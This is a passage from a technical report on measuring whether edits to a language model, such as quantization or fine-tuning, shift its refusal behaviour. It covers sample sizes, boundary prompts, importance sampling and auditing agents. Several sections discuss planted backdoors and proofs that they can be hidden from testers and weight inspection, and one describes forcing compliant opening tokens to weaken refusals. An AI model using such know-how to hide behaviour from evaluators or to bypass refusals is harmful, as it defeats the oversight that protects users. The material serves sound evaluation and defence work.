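The 5% is a guess, though, and could be badly wrong. For example, the edit might affect only requests in Portuguese when the pool is entirely in English. If the pool contains no affected prompts, the affected share of the mixture is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01%, and the tester needs 29,956 prompts. This is the worst case, and it takes ten times as many prompts as testing without the pool. In general, if a share λ of the prompts comes from traffic, the affected share of the mixture is at least λπ, so the tester needs at most about 1/λ times as many prompts as with traffic alone.

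| Share drawn from traffic, λ | Prompts needed if 5% of the pool is affected | Prompts needed if none of the pool is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 50% | 116 | 5,990 |
| 25% | 78 | 11,982 |
| 10% | 65 | 29,956 |
| 0% | 59 | No number is enough |

An even split looks better than 90 to 10. It takes 51 more prompts if the pool is good, but about 24,000 fewer if the pool is useless. Better still, the tester can run 59 prompts from the pool first, then run 2,995 from traffic only if none of the 59 changes. This takes at most 3,054 prompts. When labels also change by chance, the two steps are separate tests, so the tester has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate between them.

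### Larger changes on each prompt

Boundary prompts would still have an advantage if an edit affected every prompt equally. Let p be the probability that the original refuses a prompt. Its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. Suppose an edit moves the log-odds by a small amount δ. The slope of p against its log-odds is p(1 − p), so

change in refusal rate ≈ p(1 − p) × δ.

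A small change in the log-odds of refusal moves the refusal rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a refusal rate of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same change moves the refusal rate about 25 times as far on a prompt the model refuses half the time as on one it refuses 99% of the time.

Labels on boundary prompts are also noisier, which takes back part of the gain. If both models sample one reply per prompt, churn is about 2p(1 − p). Putting this and the shift into the earlier formula, n ≈ 7.85 × c/Δ², gives

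n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)δ)² = 15.7 / (p(1 − p)δ²).

A shift 25 times as large cuts the number of prompts needed by a factor of about 25, because churn is also 25 times as high, which adds noise. If the noise stayed the same, the factor would be about 640. The next table assumes an edit that lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.2 on every prompt.

| Original's refusal rate | Refusal rate after the edit | Prompts needed for 80% power |
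|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 1,570 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 2,450 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 4,360 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 39,600 |
| 99.9% | 99.88% | 393,000 |

The prompts don't have to be exactly at the refusal boundary. If the original model refuses them 80% of the time, detecting a change takes only about 1.6 times as many prompts as it would if the model refused them half the time.

However, the factor of 25 depends on the edit shifting every prompt's margin by the same amount, and real edits may not do this. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama fitted the line c·m + b to quantized models. It includes a uniform shift, b, but it also shrinks each margin m towards zero. An edit that only shrank margins would not affect an evenly split prompt, which has no margin to shrink. If m is the log-odds of refusal, a slight shrinking is easiest to detect where m² × p(1 − p) is largest, which is at refusal rates p of about 92%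 and 8%. Shrinking lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the changes would cancel if a tester combined the two kinds of prompt. A pool should therefore cover a range of refusal rates, and the tester should look at each part of the range separately.

Sampling near the boundary would miss the kind of edit that a tester probably fears most, such as the earlier example in which refusal fell from 0.99 to 0.20 on 0.1% of prompts. The change is obvious on any affected prompt, but a pool of evenly split prompts would contain none of them, because the model refused them 99% of the time before the edit.

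### Ordinary noise moves the same prompts

The factor p(1 − p) also applies to harmless disturbances. Between two runs of an unchanged model, about half of the labels differ on prompts it refuses 50% of the time, but only about 2% differ on prompts it refuses 99% of the time.

Random changes average out over many prompts, but a null build may also shift refusal slightly in one direction. Suppose an 8-bit null build lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.05 on every prompt, and a 4-bit build lowers them by 0.2. On prompts refused half the time, refusal falls by 1.25 points in the null build and 5 points in the 4-bit build. On prompts refused 99% of the time, it falls by 0.05 and 0.2 points. The ratio is four to one in both cases. Fewer prompts are needed to measure either shift near the boundary, but the 4-bit shift is no larger relative to the ordinary variation seen in the null build.

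A tolerance chosen for ordinary traffic is therefore wrong for a boundary pool. In this example, a tester who allowed half a point would reject the null build. The tester has to run the null build on the same boundary prompts as the edited model, and should set the tolerance from the null build's results. Setting it this way matters even more when each prompt has its own test, as in the two-stage screen.

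### When the sample needs weights

A tester who only wants to know whether anything changed can ignore how the prompts were chosen. If two models behave identically on every prompt, they behave identically on any selection of prompts, so oversampling the pool can't create a false alarm. (The selection must not depend on the replies that the tester then compares.)

Weights become necessary when the tester wants to know how common the change is in traffic. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the event is more common, and then corrects for having done so. Let t(x) be the probability of prompt x in traffic, and s(x) the probability that the tester's sampling gives it. The weight of the prompt is w(x) = t(x)/s(x). With D equal to +1 if the edit removes a refusal, −1 if it adds one and 0 otherwise, the estimated net shift in traffic is

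(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × Dᵢ.

This is right on average if the tester's sampling could have produced every prompt in traffic on which a label might change. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, state the equivalent condition for estimating how often a single model fails. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (average over traffic of w(x) × D² − Δ²).

If every weight is 1, the average is churn and this is the variance from the earlier section. Otherwise each change adds to the variance in proportion to its weight, so changes on prompts that the tester rarely samples increase it most. Mixing in some traffic, which statisticians call defensive sampling, limits the variance. If a share λ of the sample comes from traffic, s(x) is at least λ × t(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of a plain traffic sample.

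#### A few large weights

The earlier example shows how much harm a large weight can do. Suppose the pool is a recognisable 1% of traffic, and the change affects 5% of the pool and 0.1% of all traffic. Half of the affected prompts are then in the pool. The tester draws 1,000 prompts, 90% from the pool and 10% from all traffic. Prompts in the pool have a weight of 0.011, and all others have a weight of 10.

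The sample contains about 45 affected prompts from the pool. Together they add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, which is correct for that half of the true figure. The expected number of affected prompts from outside the pool is only 0.05. In about 95% of screens there are none, and the estimate comes out near 0.05%, half the true figure. In almost all the others there is exactly one, which adds a full percentage point and makes the estimate about ten times too high. Averaged over many screens, the estimates match the true figure.

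The mixture that could detect the change with 65 prompts is worse than traffic alone for estimating how common the change is. Its standard error is 0.22 points, compared with 0.10 for 1,000 prompts from traffic. The best mixture for estimation takes about 92% of its prompts from traffic and has 40% less variance than traffic alone. If the pool had contained all of the affected prompts, the original mixture would have cut the standard error to 0.01 points, but a tester can't know in advance whether the pool contains them all.

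*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns sampling replies to a fixed prompt, describes the same problem. A sampling method can make rare events more frequent in the sample and still give a very inaccurate estimate, because it hardly ever draws some of the cases that matter.

The effective sample size gives some warning:

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example it is about 101, so the 1,000 prompts would be worth about 101 random ones for estimating something unrelated to the pool. The tester can calculate this figure before running either model because it uses only the weights, but for the same reason it can be far off for a particular question. The 1,000 prompts are worth about 200 random ones when half of the affected prompts are in the pool, and about 99,000 when all of them are.

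A tester can also sample without sharply dividing the pool from traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content platform that uses existing safety models to give each item a risk score. Items with higher scores are more likely to be reviewed, and an adjustable exponent controls how much the score matters. A larger exponent finds more violations, but can reduce the effective sample size when a few scores are much higher than the rest. The score affects only which items are reviewed, and weighting the results corrects for the uneven sampling. Logged prompts could be sampled in the same way, with a score based on how close the original model is to an even split between refusing and complying.

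None of this works for a pool of handwritten prompts, because nobody knows how often those prompts occur in traffic. The tester can report the shift on that pool, but has to estimate how common the change is from the traffic portion alone.

### Tests on language models

Kim and colleagues tested prompt-level importance sampling directly. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each template. A model failed a version if most of its several replies were wrong. The failures were strongly clustered. When gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, was tested on a template about a juggler, roughly 82% of its failures involved the fraction 2/7.

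The method starts by sampling all versions equally. It then gives more probability to the slot values that appeared among the failures, and repeats this ten times. Finally, it mixes some uniform sampling back in and weights the results. In the best case, one template with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. Most gains were more than twofold, but few were close to 156-fold. On a template that Gemini failed 2.59% of the time, with failures spread more evenly, there was almost no gain and sometimes a small loss.

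Here too, the uniform portion was a safeguard that gave up relatively little of the gain. In the best case, raising the uniform portion from 10% to 50% reduced the gain from 156 to 83.

These gains are probably overstated. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes for the learning phase and reported the best trade-offs, which a tester would have to find by trial and error. The method also needs some failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a first round of 500 prompts has an 86% chance of producing none. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate. They also tested one model at a time and scored its answers as right or wrong. To compare refusals, the method would have to learn where two models differ, and changed refusals may not cluster around a few words as neatly as these errors clustered around a few numbers.

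Engineers have long used methods like importance sampling on safety-critical physical systems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used importance sampling over inputs on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies instead of prompts.

When a behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can approach the rare cases in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for replies that are far too long or repetitive. Suppose each stage keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest replies and varies them to produce new ones whose replies are at least as long. After three stages, the remaining prompts represent an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200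 model runs to estimate a probability. However, the prompts were strings of tokens chosen through another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. To use this approach for refusal, which is usually a yes-or-no label, a tester would need a graded score, such as the log-odds of refusal.

Some evidence also suggests that finding failures and estimating their frequency call for different samples. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 fine-tuned models that classify computer code. Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty found errors early, while choosing them by its internal representation of the input gave more reliable estimates of accuracy. However, strategies taken from statistical sampling improved the estimates without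 consistently finding fewer failures. Results varied a lot between tasks and models, so the best method for code may not be the best for refusals.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is based on sensitivity near an even split. Its method, B3IT, monitors what the paper calls border inputs, which are prompts whose most likely first tokens tie.

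#### Why low temperature helps

A model gives each possible token a score, and the sampling temperature τ divides these scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens matter and their scores differ by m. The probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/τ)),

and the information that one reply gives about a small change in m (its Fisher information) is p(1 − p)/τ².

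If the tokens tie, m is zero and p is 0.5 at every temperature. The information is then 1/(4τ²), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If the tokens don't tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−|m|/τ), much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the information falls to zero. The paper proves the general result for any number of tied tokens and almost every direction in which the weights could change.

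For example, suppose two tokens are tied and an edit raises the score of one by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, which takes thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%. At that lower temperature, a token that was already ahead by a full point would appear practically every time both before and after the edit.

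Exact ties occur often, even though they should almost never occur between real numbers. The paper attributes them to rounding in the model's arithmetic and to small inconsistencies between runs.

#### Finding ties and checking them

The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Two draws would reveal an even two-way tie half the time, and three would reveal it three-quarters of the time. By the paper's calculation, three draws always take fewer requests per border input found than two, and four are better than three only if more than 75% of candidates are border inputs. The difference between two and three is tiny, though. Assuming one candidate in 20 is a border input, finding one takes an average of 80 requests with two draws, 79.3 with three and 90 with four.

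The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and each later check collects three new replies per prompt. An edit to the model will usually break a tie, so that one token appears every time. But three replies to an unbroken, even two-way tie will also agree 25% of the time. With five such ties, an alarm that went off whenever a token was missing from the replies to any prompt would therefore go off in 76% of checks on an unchanged model. The paper's experiments instead use the total variation distance between the old and new replies to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. With even two-way ties, this average should be about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if every tie has broken.

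#### How well it works

The controlled tests used nine open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, along with versions edited by extra fine-tuning, removing some weights or adding random noise to the weights. B3IT had a ROC AUC of 0.9, meaning that a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one in 90% of comparisons (a useless test would score 0.5). At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, the test by Gao and colleagues run at a temperature of zero, scored 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the edit was a single step of fine-tuning.

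Even among border inputs, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one border input on 78% of them. In a separate trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and reported lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, a redirection from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The trial shows that monitoring is practical, but it can't give an error rate because nobody outside the provider knows whether the model changed in most of the other cases.

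B3IT detects any change, including one that has no effect on safety. Its prompts are meaningless fragments, and the tied tokens are usually unrelated to refusing.

Border inputs also barely transfer from one model to another. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.40 times the odds of being one on another endpoint when both served the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds when they served different models. Refusal boundaries may transfer better, since developers train many models to refuse similar things, but it would be unwise to rely on that without measuring it.

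### Building a pool for refusals

The most reliable way to find boundary prompts is to measure how often the original model refuses each candidate. If the tester has token probabilities, they can estimate this rate from the probabilities of openings that signal a refusal, as before. If they have only text, they must sample several replies per prompt, and the obvious way of doing this has a flaw that is easy to miss.

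Suppose a tester has 1,050 candidate prompts. The original model refuses 50 of them half the time and the other 1,000 only 5% of the time (assumed figures). The tester samples four replies to each prompt and keeps every prompt that gets at least one refusal and at least one compliant reply. This keeps about 44 of the 50 evenly split prompts but also about 185 of the others, so only 19% of the kept prompts are near an even split.

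Many prompts got into the pool because the model happened to refuse them once. The pool's refusal rate is about 31% in the four replies used for selection, but it will be about 14% in new replies from the same model. A tester who reused the selection replies as the original's results would conclude that a perfect copy's refusal rate had fallen by almost 18 percentage points. Both models therefore have to give new replies to the chosen prompts.

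To correct the pool, the tester runs a second round, sampling 20 new replies to each of the 229 prompts and keeping the prompts with 5 to 15 refusals. This leaves about 43 of the evenly split prompts and, on average, less than one of the others. The two rounds take about 8,800 replies from the original model, but the tester can reuse the pool for every later edit of that model.

The average refusal rate of a set is a poor guide to how many boundary prompts it contains. If a model always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the rest, the average is 50% and no prompt is near the boundary. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its sampled replies to harmless requests written like jailbreaks, and complied at least once in four replies for 91% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal,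 the model would have refused all four times on only 0.1% of prompts, but it did so on 9%. If the 17.5% and 91% figures describe the same replies, about half of the refusals came from prompts that the model refused every time, and between 11% and 34% of prompts got some refusals and some compliant replies.

#### Harmless requests that look harmful

Sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a good source of candidate prompts. The best known is XSTest, which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes as 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) combined XSTest with 962 manually filtered prompts from a larger benchmark, OR-Bench.

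In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against jailbreaks refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming on average. On XSTest, whose prompts lie near the refusal boundary, they increased refusals by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. If every changed label was a new refusal, the earlier formula gives about 94 and 49 XSTest prompts to detect these shifts. Detecting the shift of less than one point on the ordinary questions would take at least 785 prompts.

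A tester who needs more prompts can write them or have a model write them. One method is to change the request but keep the topic. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts that mention the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. The paper also puts alarming words into innocent settings, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry. *SSP-Bench* (2026) has a language model write harmless questions that contain sensitive terms. It instructs the model to keep most questions to 8 to 15 words and not to explain why they are legitimate. The last instruction is sensible because an explanation such as "for my thesis" may move a prompt away from the boundary.

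The original model may consistently refuse or consistently answer a prompt that looks borderline to its writer, so the tester still has to measure the model's refusal rate on each prompt. Wording also matters. For example, Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused jailbreak-style requests more often.

#### Harmful requests that the model only just refuses

Harmless requests are better at revealing new refusals than lost ones, because the original model complies with most of them. To detect lost refusals, the pool also needs harmful requests that the original refuses only sometimes. These are hard to find for a well-trained model, but forcing the first few tokens of the reply can create them. In Kaya's experiments, Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with harmful requests when it wrote its own opening. After eight forced tokens of compliance, the judge counted 18.0% of the original's replies as harmful. Two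 forced tokens were enough to reveal a 6.8-point shift in the 4-bit build.

Forcing the opening of a reply changes what the test measures, and Kaya's forced-start and free-start tests each missed a shift that the other found. A prompt pool should therefore include both kinds, with separate results for each. A judge should also score the replies directly for harm, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still not do what the user asked.

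Even a carefully built pool will miss a change that depends on a system prompt or trigger phrase nobody thought to include, so the tester still needs to draw some prompts from traffic. The pool also goes out of date. If an accepted edit lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2, the new model refuses only 12% of the time on prompts that the old model refused half the time. The tester has to measure the pool again when the new model becomes the original for the next comparison.

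## Shifts that appear only in particular contexts

The way to test for a context-dependent change depends on whether anyone can name the context beforehand. OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality was an option in the product, so a tester could have tried every option. But the bug in Anthropic's coding product appeared only when a session was resumed after being idle for over an hour, which few testers would think to try.

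### Contexts the tester can list

A change in behaviour may depend on the language of a request, its topic, the system prompt, the length of the conversation, or whether the model can use tools such as web search. Suppose an edit changes behaviour only when a request is in Portuguese, concerns medicine and comes with web search switched on. If each feature is independently present in an assumed 5% of traffic, all three are present in 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of prompts. By the formula for random prompts, a tester needs 23,965 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one prompt with all three.

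If the tester flips a coin to decide whether to include each of the three features in a prompt, one prompt in eight will have all three on average, and 23 prompts give about a 95% chance of at least one that does. Writing one prompt for each of the eight possible combinations guarantees a prompt with all three.

Ordinary churn increases the number of prompts needed to detect a shift, but a designed test still needs far fewer than sampling traffic. Suppose the edit lowers refusal by 10 points in this context and that churn there is 12%. Detecting the shift with 80% power then takes about 94 prompts from the context. A tester who writes 94 prompts for each of the eight combinations needs about 750 in total, while one who samples traffic needs about 750,000 to get enough from this context. Both totals assume that the tester analyses the combination separately and does not correct for checking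 several.

### Covering many features with few prompts

Twenty yes-or-no features of a prompt have about a million combinations, which is too many to try. Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. One solution is a covering design, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, occurs at least once. It works when a fault depends on only a few settings, because the others can then take any value.

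Eight prompts can cover every pair among as many as 35 features. The first prompt contains none of the features, and each feature appears in a different set of four of the other seven prompts. There are 35 such sets. Any two of them overlap, so any two features occur together in at least one prompt. Because the sets differ, each feature also occurs without the other, and the first prompt has neither.

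For combinations of three features, the tester can build the design one prompt at a time. Twenty features contain 1,140 sets of three, and each set has eight patterns of present and absent, so there are 9,120 patterns to cover. If coin flips decide which features a prompt has, it contains any given pattern with probability 1/8. Such a prompt covers an eighth of the missing patterns on average, so some prompt must cover at least that many. If the tester always adds such a prompt, at most 9,120 × (7/8)^69, or about 0.9, patterns are missing after 69 prompts, which means none are, since the number must be whole.

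The next table assumes 20 features, each independently present in 5% of traffic. The figure for pairs comes from the eight-prompt design. The other figures come from the one-at-a-time method, which needs considerably more prompts than the best designs known.

| Features that interact | Prompts that cover every combination | Random prompts from traffic for a 95% chance of one combination |
|---|---|---|
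| 2 | 8 | 1,197 |
| 3 | 69 | 23,965 |
| 4 | 175 | about 479,000 |
| 5 | 414 | about 9.6 million |

Each additional interacting feature at least doubles the minimum number of prompts in a designed test set, because t yes-or-no features have 2^t patterns and each pattern needs its own prompt. In traffic, each additional feature multiplies the number of prompts needed by 20.

Features with many values take more prompts to cover. Suppose a tester lists 12 languages, 10 topics, 5 system prompts, 4 lengths, and tools on or off, for 4,800 combinations in all. Covering every pair of values from different features takes at least 120 prompts, because each language must appear with each topic, and 120 are enough. Covering every combination of values from three features takes at least 600, and from four features at least 2,400.

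A covering design guarantees only that each combination occurs at least once, and one prompt is too few to separate a shift from churn. The tester should therefore write several different requests for each row of the design. With 30 requests for each of the 69 rows, for example, every pattern of three features occurs in at least 30 of the 2,070 prompts. The assumption that only a few features interact comes from ordinary software and may not hold for edited language models.

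### Contexts the tester cannot guess

No design covers a feature that is missing from the list. The tester can add more features, but a change that requires many of them at once soon becomes too rare to find. Thirty yes-or-no features define about a billion contexts. If the change affects exactly one context and the tester has no idea which, each prompt has about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it, however the tester chooses the prompts. A million prompts, each from a different context, would have about a 0.1% chance of including the affected one. By the limit on power derived earlier, no statistic computed from the replies can raise the chance of an alarm by more than 0.1 percentage points.

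Choosing prompts cleverly may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) studies backdoors, which are changes that someone deliberately hides in a model, for models trained on labelled examples. It proves that a backdoor can be hidden so well that finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is computationally infeasible without a secret key. There is no reason to expect an accidental side effect of quantization or fine-tuning to be so well hidden. But the result means that no screen using a practical number of prompts can be guaranteed to find every context-dependent change.

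### When detection is possible in principle

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier problem, in which the defender already has the suspicious input. In the paper's game, an attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no to every input. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger, and the attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

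With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest achievable error rate is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of 50%, the error rate of guessing. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers.

The defender's task becomes easier as the affected share shrinks, even though a screen becomes less likely to succeed. The defender uses the function's answers on a sample of other inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious one, and suspects a backdoor if the actual answer differs. The prediction is reliable only if the sample contains no altered inputs, so a smaller affected share allows a larger sample. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

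For example, with a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees an error rate of no more than about 1.5%, given enough repeats. With an ε of one in 10,000, a sample can contain only about 2,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing.

This guarantee is little practical help with a language model. The VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only changes that affect an extremely small share of inputs. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for one very broad class of functions. They also require the attacker's strategy to work for a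 randomly chosen trigger. They point out that behaviour that arises during training doesn't have to meet this requirement, so their positive results may not carry over to it.

For some simple functions, however, looking at how the function reaches its answer works much better than sampling. In a small decision tree with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the branches an input passes through. Random inputs rarely reach a very deep leaf, so an input that does is suspicious.

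### Side effects on unrelated prompts

An edit aimed at one context often changes behaviour in others, and a tester can look for these side effects without knowing which context was targeted. The single-letter prompt that revealed one step of fine-tuning is an extreme case. Side effects in ordinary text can also hint at what the edit was about. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama 3 model with a copy whose weights they had edited to change ten facts. The edited copy often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt. At least one of the ten edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. A standard test that measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no shift.

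Fine-tuning on documents about a single subject can change a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) so much that the subject can be identified from its activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding a roughly equal amount of unrelated text to the training data can hide this trace. The evidence on mixing comes from one small model, but it suggests that the trace partly reflects overfitting to a narrow set of documents. Mixing new examples with general data is therefore likely to produce fewer side effects, so the absence of side effects is poor evidence that nothing changed in some particular context.

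### Asking a model to propose the differences

Most of the screens described so far need a judge who knows which behaviour to label. Pope and colleagues instead had a language model suggest what might have changed. Their method works in three steps:

1. The tester groups prompts into contexts by topic, collects replies from both models, and sets some of the prompts aside.
2. For each context, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ.
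3. A second language model reads replies to the held-out prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the hypothesis. A statistical test then checks whether the scores separate the two models.

The method tests many hypotheses, so it controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false) at 5%. If the two models were identical, it would accept at least one hypothesis in at most about 5% of runs, provided the tests are valid.

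They first tested the method on 36 artificial changes, in which an instruction gave one copy of a model a persona. They ran each comparison four times, and every run produced at least one accepted hypothesis that described the persona, even though they counted only contexts unrelated to it. On average, the persona showed in 65% of those contexts. But these changes affected nearly every reply, so they were much easier to find than a rare shift.

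Real edits gave more varied results. The table shows the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs. The first edit trained a model on another model's reasoning, and the last trained a model to forget Harry Potter.

| Edit | Statements about values and personality (135 contexts) | Sentences to complete (50 contexts) | Questions about misconceptions (15 contexts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
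| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the result depended on which prompts were used. The first set revealed no differences in any of 135 contexts. On the second set, the edited model more often left sentences incomplete or got facts wrong, although the effect was mild. Pope and colleagues take the zero on the first set as a sign that the method does not produce false differences. A null build would test this more directly, because the two models in that row do differ.

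The method is poorly suited to detecting rare behaviours. If an edit adds a behaviour to 1% of replies in a context, the 20 pairs have only an 18% chance of including an example. A hypothesis about the behaviour would also be hard to confirm, because the weakest hypotheses that passed the test had an AUC of about 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. If the new behaviour is the only difference and the second model always recognises it, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the share of replies that show it, so the behaviour would have to appear in about 14% of replies to reach 0.57. With more held-out replies, the test could confirm weaker differences, but only if the first model had noticed them.

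### Agents that choose their own prompts

A method that uses a fixed set of prompts can detect changes only in the contexts those prompts cover. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team built agents that write their own prompts. Each agent is a language model that starts from one seed prompt. It has up to ten turns to question the two models being compared, with up to five samples at a time from each. It must then report a difference that held up under further testing, or say that it found none. The team ran the agent from 50 seed prompts in each comparison.

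To test the agents, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as replying in French, that applied only under a certain condition. The conditions varied in how often the 50 seed prompts met them. All 50 were in English, four mentioned an animal, and none contained a spelling mistake. One agent worked out that the model replied in French to short prompts, and put the limit at about 175 characters (the real condition was fewer than 30 words).

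The agents were much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. For example, when a model changed its Python indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal, an agent noticed the change but attributed it to all Python code. Another agent entirely missed that a model switched to British English after a spelling mistake, and instead reported an unrelated difference in how the model described itself. Google DeepMind cautions that this gap may reflect the examples the team chose. The agents rarely reported a difference when the two models were identical.

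For subtler changes, such as replies about 10% longer than usual, agents that compared two models almost always did better than agents that examined only one.

An agent can find a shift with fewer prompts than random sampling when the model's responses to prompts close to the affected context contain clues. For example, if the model answers a short prompt in French, the agent can try other lengths to find the limit below which this happens. But if the behaviour appears only when every part of the condition is present, the agent has no clues until it happens to try a prompt that meets the full condition.

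Side effects can also mislead an agent. The team tried a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. The agents correctly reported shorter replies, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, but they never reported the assumption about gender. The team attributes this to the test model, because its fine-tuning had changed so much else. But developers screening a model could realistically face the same problem, since an edit can easily have conspicuous harmless effects alongside a harmful one that is harder to notice.

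### Inspecting the weights

A tester with the weights of both models can look for the change there. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) first tried using KL divergence to compare a model's first-token probabilities on different sets of prompts. The model refuses harmful requests unless they contain a planted phrase. KL was large between harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones, because the model usually began its refusals with "Sorry". It was much smaller between harmless requests and harmful ones that contained the phrase, because the model answered both with openings such as "Sure". A high KL therefore indicated normal refusals, not the planted behaviour.

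This comparison used a single model, so it does not show that KL between an original and an edited model would fail to detect the change. On prompts containing the phrase, that KL would probably be large, because one model would refuse and the other would comply. The tester would have trouble finding such prompts.

Their alternative starts by subtracting the original model's weights from the edited model's. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions in which the edit changed each layer's output most. The tester runs ordinary traffic through the edited model and records how strongly its activations normally align with each direction. The method flags any prompt whose activations align with a direction more or less strongly than normal.

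Zhong and Raghunathan tested the weight-based method on nine kinds of fine-tuned model with planted behaviour. On eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of replies to prompts that set off the behaviour. On the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because words from the planted phrases were common in the ordinary traffic. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts on all nine. On five of the models, they also tested a detector that uses only the replies. With a 2% false-positive rate, that detector caught between 0.3% and 32% of the prompts that set off the behaviour, while the weight-based method caught at least 98.7%. For models trained to forget a subject, the weight-based method flagged between 36% and 95% of replies about that subject.

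The method still needs a prompt from the affected context, and Zhong and Raghunathan say it cannot find a planted phrase that never occurs in the traffic examined. However, it can reduce the number of replies to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in a million is affected, and that the method flags every affected prompt and 0.5% of the others. The tester still has to run about three million prompts through the edited model for a 95% chance of including an affected one, but only has to compare the two models' replies to the roughly 15,000 flagged prompts.

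This approach suits fine-tuning better than quantization, because fine-tuning often concentrates its changes in a few directions, while quantization's rounding errors are probably spread too widely for a few directions to stand out. It also isn't guaranteed to detect a change that someone has deliberately hidden. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a large class of networks, altered and honestly trained models can be statistically almost indistinguishable, even to someone who has all the weights. Their result applies to a network examined by itself, and a tester who also has the weights from before the edit has more information.

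## Shifts that appear in only a few of a prompt's possible replies

A tester may use the right prompt and still miss a change, because the edited model misbehaves on that prompt only once in several thousand replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests, taking one reply to each request with greedy decoding and 10,000 with random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them across the random samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%.

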